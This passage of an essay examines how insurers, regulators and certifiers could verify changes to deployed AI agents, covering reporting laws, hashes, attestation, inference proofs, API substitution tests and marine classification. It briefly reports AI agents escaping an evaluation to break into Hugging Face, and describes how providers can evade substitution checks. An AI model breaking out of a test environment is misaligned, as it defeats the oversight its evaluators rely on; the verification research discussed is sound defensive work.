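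Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, defend the choice of reporting over liability. They argue that insurers lack the data to price many AI risks or to know which safeguards work, and that mandatory reports could supply it. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 did not require a report when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because it defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents were in an evaluation when they escaped. In this first test of mandatory reporting, an insurer relying on California's reports would have missed one of the most informative incidents of the year.

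New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. As later amended, the act largely follows California's approach, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| Law | Who must act | When, for a change | Evidence | Does an outsider have to agree? |
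|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, notified-body route | Provider | Before an intended change | Documents, test results, data; model access as a last resort | Yes |
| AI Act, internal control | Provider | Before putting a substantially modified system into use | The provider's own assessment | No |
| FDA change plan | Device manufacturer | Once, before the device goes on sale | Listed changes, test protocol, impact assessment | Yes, to the plan |
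| SB 53 | Frontier developer | Before or at release | Published report | No |

### Bills that would license the checkers

Some legislators want to give private assessors an official role without making their approval compulsory. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill that stalled in committee, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Supporters now usually call such bodies independent verification organisations. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers a legal advantage in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The organisation could also have withdrawn the certificate.

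This would give a certifier leverage that AIUC lacks, because a developer that lost its certificate would lose legal protection even if no customer cared about the certificate. Whether this led to a check on modifications would depend on the certificate's terms. If it covered a named version and lapsed after a material change, the developer would have a reason to seek approval first. Most updates would pass unexamined under a certificate that covered the company's general practices. The protection would also matter little to a developer that didn't expect lawsuits.

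Goyal and colleagues note that some proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier developers. Another bill on these developers, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), was introduced in Congress in July 2026.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web then reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would put the burden of proof on the government, whereas a provider under Annex VII has to satisfy the notified body. An ordinary bad update, such as one that doubled the rate of wrong refunds, would fall far below the threshold for blocking a model. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because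 the wording was not precise enough.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The waiting period is unusual because it applies to a change in a company's internal use of a model, which neither a release report nor a customer's contract would cover. It could also give outside evaluators time to finish before the change took effect. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control.

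### A veto without a statute on modifications

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which Congress wrote for trade, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order the same month had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

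For a deployer, this was like an upstream change with no retirement schedule. A refund agent that depended on either model would have needed a substitute for 19 days. Anthropic's usual 60 days' notice could not have helped, because Anthropic did not make the decision.

The episode also shows that a government can stop a deployed model quickly, without persuading a court of imminent catastrophe. But the developer had no published test to pass. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the voluntary framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell what evidence developers are expected to provide under it, or whether a retrained version of a released model would need the same 30 days.

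## How an outsider can confirm which system is running

Evidence about a change is useless to an outsider if the business is running something else. Suppose the retailer sends its insurer 3,000 good test results for the replacement model. The insurer can rely on them only if four claims are true:

1. The retailer ran the tests on the version it named.
2. That version is now answering customers.
3. Nothing else in the system has changed since the tests, including the instructions, the tools and the refund limit.
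4. Nobody has altered the records since.

In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without seeing everything inside them. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of the meeting by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version of a model is running as technically feasible with current methods. But this covers only the second claim, and the most convincing methods need the developer's help. The retailer can do much of the rest itself.

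### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a digest. The same file always produces the same digest, and changing one letter produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same digest under a modern hash function.

When the retailer finishes testing its new instructions, it could email the insurer the file's digest, which doesn't reveal the instructions. If a dispute arises a year later, the retailer hands over the file and the insurer calculates its digest. A match shows that this exact file existed when the email arrived. The procedure takes seconds and costs almost nothing.

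The email matters as much as the hash, because if the retailer kept the digest to itself, it could rewrite the file after a loss, calculate a new digest and claim it was the original. A digital signature also identifies who approved the file. The head of customer service signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. But a signature doesn't make a statement true. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that when an AI company signs a receipt naming the model it used, the signature comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

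A digest also doesn't show that the live agent is using the file. The retailer could have the agent's software calculate a digest of the instructions each time it loads them, refuse any file without a valid signature, and store the digest with each conversation. The software should hash the text that reaches the model. Grok's old instructions came back in July 2025 through an update to other code, so a digest of the official instructions file might not have changed. Customers' messages and order records differ in every conversation, so the software would have to hash the fixed text separately.

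The retailer can't hash a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because they stay on the developer's servers. The developer could publish a digest of the weights, but the retailer couldn't check that the servers were using those weights.

### Logs that reveal editing

An ordinary log is only as trustworthy as the person who can edit it. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the digest of the entry before it. Suppose a payment system recorded on 2 April that the refund limit rose from $50 to $500. If an employee later changes the date to 2 May, the entry's digest changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

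An administrator could still recalculate every later entry to make the chain look intact. To prevent this, the retailer can regularly send the latest digest to an outsider. Nobody can then rewrite the earlier entries without contradicting the outsider's copy. If somebody raises the limit on a Saturday and deletes the entry on Monday, a daily digest would expose the deletion, but a monthly one probably wouldn't.

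The payment system should write a log entry automatically whenever the limit changes, because a log can't reveal an event that was never recorded. Somebody also has to switch logging on. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Amazon Bedrock, a service through which businesses rent models, does not log model requests by default. A retailer that discovered this after a loss would have no Bedrock record of what its agent had received or written.

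### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation is a signed statement, often produced by hardware, of which software and model a machine is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read or change it. When the environment starts, the chip hashes the loaded software and signs the hash with a key that is supposed to be impossible to extract.

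Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to test a secret model with secret questions:

1. A secure environment starts from a published software image. The developer and the auditor check its attestation.
2. The developer sends its weights in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with its test code and questions. Neither sees the other's material.
3. The environment hashes everything, runs the tests and signs a statement that ties the digests of the model and the tests to the result. The statement goes into a public log.
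4. When a customer later uses the model, another secure environment loads the weights and compares their digest with the log. It stops if they differ. Otherwise, it returns each answer with an attestation linking it to the tested model.

The procedure supports the first two claims for the model, and the public log supports the fourth. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use the procedure in court after an accident to prove that an auditor had tested the model that was driving. The retailer could do the same after a wrong refund, if the developer of its model offered the service.

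Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow and expensive because it ran on Amazon hardware without graphics processors (GPUs). It used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit in memory, and answered 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without the secure environment and $0.12 on a GPU. The prototype generated fewer than two tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU. The researchers expect that secure GPUs could cut the extra cost to about five times that of ordinary use.

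Frontier models are harder to run in secure environments. According to FAR.AI's summary, current environments generally don't suit large-scale use of models whose weights take up several terabytes. Customers must also trust the chip maker, and noze reports that NVIDIA's documentation for its H100 chip excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the chip protects against. Song says the approach depends on particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium.

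A developer can use attestation without publishing its weights. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate proposal with a similar name, open-source server software runs a secret model. The customer can read the server's code and confirm through attestation that the machine is running it. The server calculates the digest of the weights, and a certificate links that digest to a test result, such as a score for resisting hidden instructions. An insurer could then confirm that the live model is the one that received that score.

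The retailer could also attest its own part of the agent. The instructions, tool connections and limit checks in that part are tiny compared with a frontier model and don't need a GPU. This would give the insurer good evidence for the third claim even if the developer did nothing, provided the payment system was inside the attested software or logged its own changes.

### Proofs that a model wrote an answer

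Cryptographers have a method that doesn't require trust in a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights. With each answer, the provider produces a mathematical proof that the committed weights generate that answer from the prompt. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the answer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

The obstacle has been the amount of computation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, takes 803 seconds to prove each step of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, plus another 23 days for the commitments.

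On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a much faster research prototype that it built with collaborators at the universities EPFL and MIT and the company StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its performance on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token:

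| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once per 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| GPU time compared with running the model normally | About 72 times as much, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve would take about nine seconds at its reported speed.

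An overhead of 72 times would be unaffordable for a developer serving millions of customers, but might be tolerable for one retailer. If each of its 100,000 yearly refund conversations fit within 1,024 tokens, proving all of them would take about 259 hours on one GPU and cost less than $800 a year, assuming a price of $3 an hour. The proofs would take up 1.9 terabytes. Checking a random 1% of conversations would be far cheaper and would still probably expose a provider that often used another model.

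The agent reads the returns policy, the order and earlier messages, which could easily exceed FlashProve's current limit of 1,024 tokens. The proof also applies to a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely token, whereas commercial services generally use floating-point arithmetic and some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's researchers compared 192 answers from ordinary floating-point inference with the whole-number version's choices, and none matched at every token. An honest provider running its usual service could therefore fail the check.

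A valid proof can also cover less than a customer assumes. Ticong notes that the proof authenticates only the tokens selected for checking, and that the customer needs to get the commitment from a trusted party. If the insurer got the commitment from the provider under suspicion, it would learn only that the provider had used a fixed model, but not which one. Anthropic has not announced plans to add FlashProve to its commercial services.

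Song's system tries to solve the arithmetic problem by checking the floating-point computation that the provider ran. Its commitment also covers hidden instructions and sampling rules, so it could detect changes to those as well as to the weights. To save work, it checks random samples, and at the default setting a provider could skip just under half of the computation and always pass. Lowering that share to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song is an independent researcher working alone, and the main demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, for which a proof took 450 seconds of GPU time.

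Other designs give up secrecy to save time. *Sable* (2026) needs 40 to 64 times less proving time than zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because of better hardware, but doesn't hide the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a 7-billion-parameter model's computation in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof, and then opens selected values, including some of the weights, for checking. Both suit open-weight models, which anyone can download, better than the closed model behind the refund agent.

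An outsider with its own copy of the model can rerun requests and compare the results, but identical requests don't always produce identical answers. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers, even with the randomness setting at zero, because small rounding differences accumulated. In their method, the provider and the checker use the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, and more than 98% of tokens then match. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished a normal model from one compressed to 4-bit precision almost perfectly. Small changes were harder to detect when the two sides used different GPUs.

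The retailer could use this method if it ran its agent on an open-weight model from a hosting company. With a closed model, only the developer or an evaluator inside the company could use it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported in October 2026 that the company had built a prototype that checks whether production outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic also now signs all its internal token traffic, which has already exposed one rare, harmless fault. This protects Anthropic against tampering by insiders, but its customers still can't check the results.

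### Comparing answers through the API

Without the developer's cooperation, an outsider can only send questions through the API, the connection through which customers' software calls the model, and study the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. They collected answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy and from the API, and measured similarity by counting the positions at which two answers had the same token. The test statistic is:

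D = (average similarity within the trusted sample) + (average similarity within the API sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

If the same model wrote both samples, D should be close to zero. Suppose answers from the same sample match at 30% of positions, but answers from different samples match at only 24%. D is then 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.48 = 0.12. To check whether this could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and count how often D is at least 0.12.

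The test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of known models, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a model) serving Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 each. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. The difference could come from compression, a faulty setting or a swapped model.

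Later researchers found ways to defeat the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) showed that a provider could avoid detection by sending a random 20% of requests to another model. It also found that differences in serving software could trigger false alarms about honest providers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares each API answer with many answers from a local copy of the model, using queries that a provider would struggle to recognise as a test.

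*API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) evaluated both kinds of test under harder conditions. Providers legitimately use different temperatures, penalties and default instructions, so the paper set every test's threshold to tolerate those differences. With 200 requests, neither older method ever detected a provider that used another model for 10% of its answers. The paper's own method first adjusts for shifts that affect the whole batch, then counts individual answers that remain very surprising under the claimed model. In 13 of 16 settings it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% across 26 endpoints that appeared honest. But in one setting it almost never detected an older release of the same model, even when that release supplied 25% of the answers.

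API-TAIL also needs the claimed model's weights. For a closed model, *KBF* (2026) compares a suspect reseller with the developer's official API, using questions at the edge of the model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions in its trial and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With so few comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 17%, at 95% confidence.

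A retailer that buys access through a reseller has more reason to run such a check. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", which resell access without documenting where it comes from, and found that some endpoints sold under one model's name had fingerprints that matched a different model. KBF would be of little use to a retailer that buys directly, because KBF uses the official API as its reference.

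Agents are harder to check because many serving systems discard the model's text when it calls a tool and pass on only the structured action, as *AgentProv* (2026) points out. The refund agent's most important output is a payment request, which a test that compares prose may miss. Instructions added by the provider can also distort the text enough for such tests to wrongly flag an honest provider. *AgentProv* therefore examines how models choose and use tools.

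### When the developer changes the model

Because the retailer calls a fixed version of the model, it should get weeks or months of notice before that version retires, and can schedule its tests around the date. But the developer may still alter the servers, the filters or the software that runs the model in the meantime, and retirement notices don't cover those changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

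A system that runs under one model's name can also use a second model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in one benchmark, Claude Fable 5 classified some science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to Claude Opus 4.8 mid-task. A separate log event recorded the switch, but the response did not. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a related case in which Anthropic made a fallback for questions about frontier AI development visible after public criticism. A retailer that saves only the agent's replies might wrongly tell its insurer that one model had handled every refund, so it should save the log events too.

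A customer can detect unannounced changes by comparing an endpoint's current behaviour with its past behaviour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the letter "x" and requests one token of output, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. It averages these probabilities over repeated requests and tests whether the averages have changed. The method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

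Researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months. The method flagged 36 likely changes at six providers, at rates between 0.8 and 2.2 per endpoint per year. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities the method needs.

The 2026 method needs only the model's text output. The customer sends random inputs three times each at the lowest randomness setting and keeps those that produce more than one answer. On these "border inputs", the model is nearly tied between two tokens, so a tiny change in the model can change which one it picks. The customer later resends them and checks whether the mix of answers has shifted. Most commercial endpoints had usable border inputs, and finding them usually took fewer than 1,500 requests. Detection cost about a thirtieth as much as with earlier text-only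 methods.

For the refund agent, the retailer should record this baseline on the day it runs its regression tests. An unchanged result months later is evidence that the live endpoint still behaves like the one the retailer tested. This partly connects the first two claims without the developer's help.

The alarm needs a strict threshold, because hourly checks would produce about 438 false alarms a year at the 5% level but about one at a level of 1 in 10,000. A genuine alarm might also come from a harmless change of hardware, so the retailer would have to rerun its refund tests to find out whether the change mattered. It should also repeat them regularly, perhaps every month, because a detector that uses one-token answers may miss a change that affects only long conversations. Brundage and colleagues propose automated monitoring for auditors that would also cover "configuration drift", meaning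 changes in a system's settings.

### What the retailer can prove about the refund agent

The retailer can document the parts it controls much better than the model:

| Part of the agent | Evidence available without the developer | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Dated digest of the approved file; digest of the text loaded for each conversation | The software recording the digests could be dishonest, unless the retailer attests it |
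| Refund limit | Automatic entry in a tamper-evident log; bank records of actual refunds | Somebody could bypass the payment system's log |
| Tools | Digest of the software and settings the retailer runs itself | An outside supplier could change its service behind the same address |
| Model | Fixed version name, fallback events, regular checks for changes | The developer could be running different weights |

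The bank records are useful because the retailer can't rewrite them. If the retailer's log lists a $50 limit for April, but the bank records show a $400 refund on 10 April and the payment system has no employee approval for it, either the log is wrong or somebody evaded the limit.

While the old version of a model is available, an insurer can replay a disputed conversation with the saved instructions and see how often the agent makes the same mistake. Once the developer shuts the model down, the insurer has only the saved conversations and test results.

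### Confirming a change after a loss, or before it goes live

A simple arrangement could be enough for the insurer to handle a claim. Before each change, the retailer puts the approval record, test results, instructions, tool settings, refund limit and model name into one folder and emails the folder's digest to the insurer. The live system records every change in a tamper-evident log, along with the model name and a digest of the instructions for each conversation. The retailer sends the log's latest digest to the insurer daily and keeps the files until the deadline for claims has passed. Software can do nearly all of this, and the insurer doesn't need to read anything unless a loss occurs.

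If a customer disputes a refund from 10 April, the insurer can recalculate the digests and see which instructions and limit the log records for that day. It can also check whether the retailer had its test results before the limit rose on 2 April or produced them later. The arrangement doesn't show that the tests were good. A retailer determined to cheat could send the insurer one set of files and run another, and the insurer would have to look for contradictions in the bank records and customers' emails.

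To confirm a change before it goes live, an insurer would need the tests run on the exact configuration the retailer plans to use, either by an assessor it trusts or in an attested environment. The insurer would then sign that configuration's digest. The retailer's agent and payment system would run in secure environments that reject any configuration without the insurer's signature, so an administrator couldn't switch the change on early. The developer would have to attest the model's weights, or supply proofs, during the tests and afterwards.

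The last requirement is the hardest to meet, since it depends on the developer and the technology isn't ready for ordinary use of the largest models. Without it, the insurer would have to accept a fixed version name and regular checks for changes. The $500 limit is easier, because the payment system enforces it whatever the model produces. The retailer and its insurer could lock that limit now, without the developer's help.

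## When private enforcement works and when it fails

The insurer can lock the refund limit only if the retailer agrees, and the retailer may prefer a competing insurer that doesn't ask for the lock. Shipowners have much less choice. Merchant shipping has the best-developed system in which an outsider checks changes and an insurer can withdraw cover if the owner skips a check.

### How a ship loses its class and its insurance

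Classification societies publish technical rules for ships and send surveyors to check that ships comply. A ship that complies is "in class". The system began in 1760, when marine insurers at Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a committee to assess the ships that owners wanted to insure. *Classification societies* (2022), a paper by the International Association of Classification Societies, reports that its members' rules now cover more than 90% of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage.

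Suppose an owner wants to lengthen a cargo ship by adding a section to the hull. Class rules generally require the society to approve the plans before the yard starts, and a surveyor attends the work. If the owner goes ahead without asking for a surveyor, the consequences can build up quickly:

1. The society can suspend the ship's class until it has completed any surveys it considers necessary. If the suspension lasts more than six months, it withdraws class.
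2. It informs the owner and the flag state, the country where the owner registered the ship. It also publishes the suspension and tells the ship's insurers if they ask.
3. The flag state generally invalidates the ship's certificates for construction and equipment. An international safety convention, SOLAS, requires ships to meet a recognised society's rules or an equivalent national standard.
4. The hull insurance, which covers damage to the ship itself, ends.

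The fourth consequence comes from the insurance contract. Cefor's *Clause 4*, a commentary by the Nordic association of marine insurers, quotes a standard set of London clauses under which cover ends automatically when the society suspends or withdraws class, unless the insurers agree otherwise in writing. If the ship is at sea, cover continues until the next port. If the ship lost its class because of damage the policy covers, cover ends only if the ship leaves that port without the society's approval. The Polish insurer PZU's version of the clause also ends cover when a periodic survey becomes overdue, unless the society has granted an extension.

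This gives the society, an outside party, the right to approve or refuse changes, and the insurer enforces that right without judging the engineering. Losing class also ends the whole hull policy, whereas breaking one safeguard in the retailer's policy might affect only the claims connected with it. The owner may also lose the ship's safety certificates and so be unable to trade. A retailer under the same system would need an assessor's approval before raising its refund limit to $500. If it raised the limit without approval, it could lose its insurance and the right to run the agent.

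But the society first has to find out about the work. IACS notes that a surveyor may go on board only once in twelve months, and then examines only a sample of the structure. Between visits, the society depends on the owner to report damage, defects and alterations. Relying on the owner works better for ships than it would for AI agents, because lengthening a hull takes weeks in a shipyard in front of many witnesses, while an employee can change an agent's refund limit alone in a few seconds.

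### Ships that sank in class

The tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. It was in class at the time. The previous year, its owner had moved it from one classification society, Bureau Veritas, to another, RINA, which renewed its class after repairs. French courts convicted RINA of causing pollution through negligence, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012.

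The *Prestige* was also in class when its hull failed off Galicia in November 2002. The tanker sank six days later, and more than 60,000 tonnes of oil escaped. The American Bureau of Shipping had surveyed the ship earlier that year. Spain sued the society in New York and lost in 2012, because the appeal court found too little evidence that it had been reckless.

The hull clause could not have prevented either disaster, because neither ship had lost its class. The clause requires an owner to keep a certificate, so its value depends on how strictly the classification society surveys ships. An AI insurer that required a certificate would have the same problem, and the certifiers' conflicts of interest would make it worse.

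Owners can also leave a strict society for a more lenient one. Under the London wording, a change of society ends the insurance unless the insurers agree to continue it. Cefor explains that under the milder Nordic rules, cover continues but the insurer may cancel with 14 days' notice. The societies have a joint procedure for transfers, partly so that a new society gets the ship's papers. IACS (2024) revised it in October 2024 to require additional plans and documents for passenger ships, starting in January 2026.

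Insurers have also had to defend their terms against shipowners. Allen (1995) reports in *The Institute Time Clauses-Hulls 1/11/95* that the International Chamber of Shipping and groups of Asian and Greek shipowners threatened the London market while it was preparing stricter clauses. The clauses took effect anyway, and required owners to keep their ships in class throughout the policy with a society the insurers had agreed to.

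### Appliances and nuclear plants

Underwriters Laboratories, which AIUC's Kvist cites as a precedent, was founded in 1894, after electrical equipment had created new fire hazards. Trout and colleagues report that insurers came to use its mark to decide whether to cover a product, and that laws later adopted the mark. The precedent is weaker for modifications to AI systems, because a toaster's design doesn't change after a customer buys it.

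Nuclear insurers keep checking after a plant opens. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators founded an institute that accredits training programmes and sends experts from other plants to inspect members. They also have a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, owned by its policyholders. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and that serious incidents have declined sharply. Insurers probably deserve some of the credit. But a federal regulator also licenses and inspects the plants, and operators knew that another accident could ruin the whole industry, so it's unclear from the decline alone how much each contributed.

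### What cyber insurance did and did not achieve

Scholars call the idea that insurers can make businesses safer "regulation by insurance." Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, doubt it will work for AI, because it largely failed in cybersecurity. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to work out how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which controls worked, reward customers who adopted them, and update their requirements every year, much faster than a regulator could.

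The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it did little to strengthen customers' security. Insurers mostly relied on questionnaires, which can't show how well a company has set up its security controls. A company might truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, for example, but forget to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers therefore set prices by revenue and industry, so a customer that improved its security saw little change in its premium. Insurers did not expect the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and Schwarcz and Wolff note that many premiums doubled or tripled.

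Insurers don't always learn from claims either. They often appoint lawyers to oversee investigations after an attack, and those lawyers sometimes prefer not to have a record of which safeguards were missing, because it could help someone suing the customer. An AI insurer might have the same reason not to ask why the retailer approved its $500 limit based on 300 replayed claims.

Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for narrow performance guarantees like Munich Re's, but they expect insurers to know even less about most other AI risks than cyber insurers knew about cyber risks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the controls customers describe exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed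 a way to verify such things.

Schwarcz had already criticised the wider theory in a 2022 article with Kenneth Abraham, *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, summarises the objections of such critics, who argue that insurers sometimes underprice risks to win customers, fail to coordinate with one another, or encourage customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information.

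### When Trout expects insurers to reduce harm

Trout accepts that these failures happen and tries to predict where. His baseline is how much care a business takes without insurance. Buying insurance normally reduces that care, but the insurer can counter this by inspecting, setting conditions or charging more for risky behaviour. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's pressure outweighs this moral hazard.

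Insurers can help most when a company would otherwise take too little care, for example because it couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, is racing a competitor, expects a government bailout or underestimates rare disasters. Whether they do help depends on the type of risk, customer and insurer, and on how the insurance market works.

Trout sees the greatest potential for insurance in catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers, and he applies this to frontier developers. He sees much less in small risks and in accidents involving a company's own products, because customers already punish a company that sells bad products. The refund agent is a poor candidate on this view, because the retailer pays for its own wrong refunds and so already has a reason to test the new model. Insuring most of those losses could make it test less. Trout's employer, AIUC, did not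 fund this research.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies to Schwarcz and Wolff that even crude pricing can discourage excessive risk, because premiums rise as a company grows or uses AI more widely. This is a fair point about how much risky activity a business does, but it helps much less with modifications. If the retailer's premium depended on the total value of its refunds, the $500 limit might raise the premium, but by the same amount whether the retailer had tested the limit 3,000 times or not at all.

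He also points out that testers can attack a live AI system cheaply, whereas nuclear insurers had no comparable way to test a reactor. Even so, those insurers estimated in the 1970s that there would be about one serious incident every 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time estimated one every 20,000 reactor-years.

### Prevention or better customers?

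Figures in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggest that cyber insurers reduce losses. Some of these are loss ratios, meaning an insurer's claims as a share of its premiums. Among the 20 largest cyber insurance groups in the US, the quartile with the lowest ratios consistently did more than 20% better than the market. The gap between the best and worst quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. Trout and colleagues conclude that careful selection of customers, required controls and security advice all contributed, and that accurate pricing alone can't explain the differences.

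An insurer can lower its loss ratio, the share of premiums it pays out in claims, without preventing any attacks. Suppose it has 100 customers who each pay $10,000, and their claims total $600,000, a ratio of 60%. If it turns away the 20 riskiest customers, who account for half the claims, it collects $800,000 and pays out $300,000, and the ratio falls to 37.5%. The 20 businesses it rejected still suffer the same attacks. The insurer could also keep all 100 customers and raise premiums by a fifth, lowering the ratio to 50%.

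Luck also affects the comparison, which sorts insurers by their results. Even if all 20 groups were equally skilled, the five with the lowest ratios in a given year would look better than the rest, and a year with more large claims would probably widen the gap. Trout and colleagues note that Beazley and Corvus, which combine insurance with security services, report similarly low ratios. That makes it less likely that luck alone explains the gap, but those two insurers may also be better at choosing customers.

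The second comparison comes from a survey of German businesses. Losses from cyberattacks rose by about 70% over four years among insured businesses, compared with 250% across the economy. This is better evidence of prevention, because raising premiums doesn't reduce a customer's losses. However, insured businesses may have been more careful from the start, and insurers may have become choosier about whom they covered.

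Insurers could limit the rise in their customers' average losses by dropping careless businesses, without making anyone safer. Suppose careful businesses lose €10,000 a year on average and careless ones €40,000, and insurers begin with equal numbers of each, for an average of €25,000. Attacks then become 3.5 times as costly for everyone, matching the 250% rise, so the averages become €35,000 and €140,000. If insurers dropped careless customers until they made up only 7% of the total, the average loss among insured businesses would be about €42,000, roughly 70% higher than at the start.

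A fall from 50% careless customers to 7% in four years would be drastic, so selection probably isn't the whole explanation unless careless and careful businesses differ by more than this. Selection can also lead to prevention, since some rejected businesses will improve their security to get cover.

Insurers could use renewal dates to test whether a requirement prevents losses or only selects safer customers. If an insurer introduced a requirement for every policy renewing from January, customers with January renewals would have to comply months before those with November renewals. The two groups should otherwise be similar, so fewer successful attacks on the January group before November would be good evidence that the requirement prevents attacks. An AI insurer could do the same with a rule on testing modifications. It would still have to count losses among customers who left because of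 the requirement, since their departure could make the remaining group look safer.

Even clear evidence that cyber insurance prevents incidents would only partly apply to checks on AI modifications. A business sets up multi-factor authentication once and then maintains it, but a requirement to test an agent before every change adds a new expense, and often a delay, each time.

### When complying is worth the cost

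A simple model shows when a business will accept that cost. Suppose it wants to make a change, and its insurer or certifier demands test results and a waiting period first. The business gains more by complying than by going ahead anyway if:

cost of testing and delay < p × q × L + v

Here *p* is the chance of a claim, *q* is the chance that the insurer can prove the business broke the rule and refuse to pay, *L* is the amount of cover, and *v* is what the certificate is worth to the business through its customers. A business that breaks the rule can expect to lose *p* × *q* × *L* in insurance payments.

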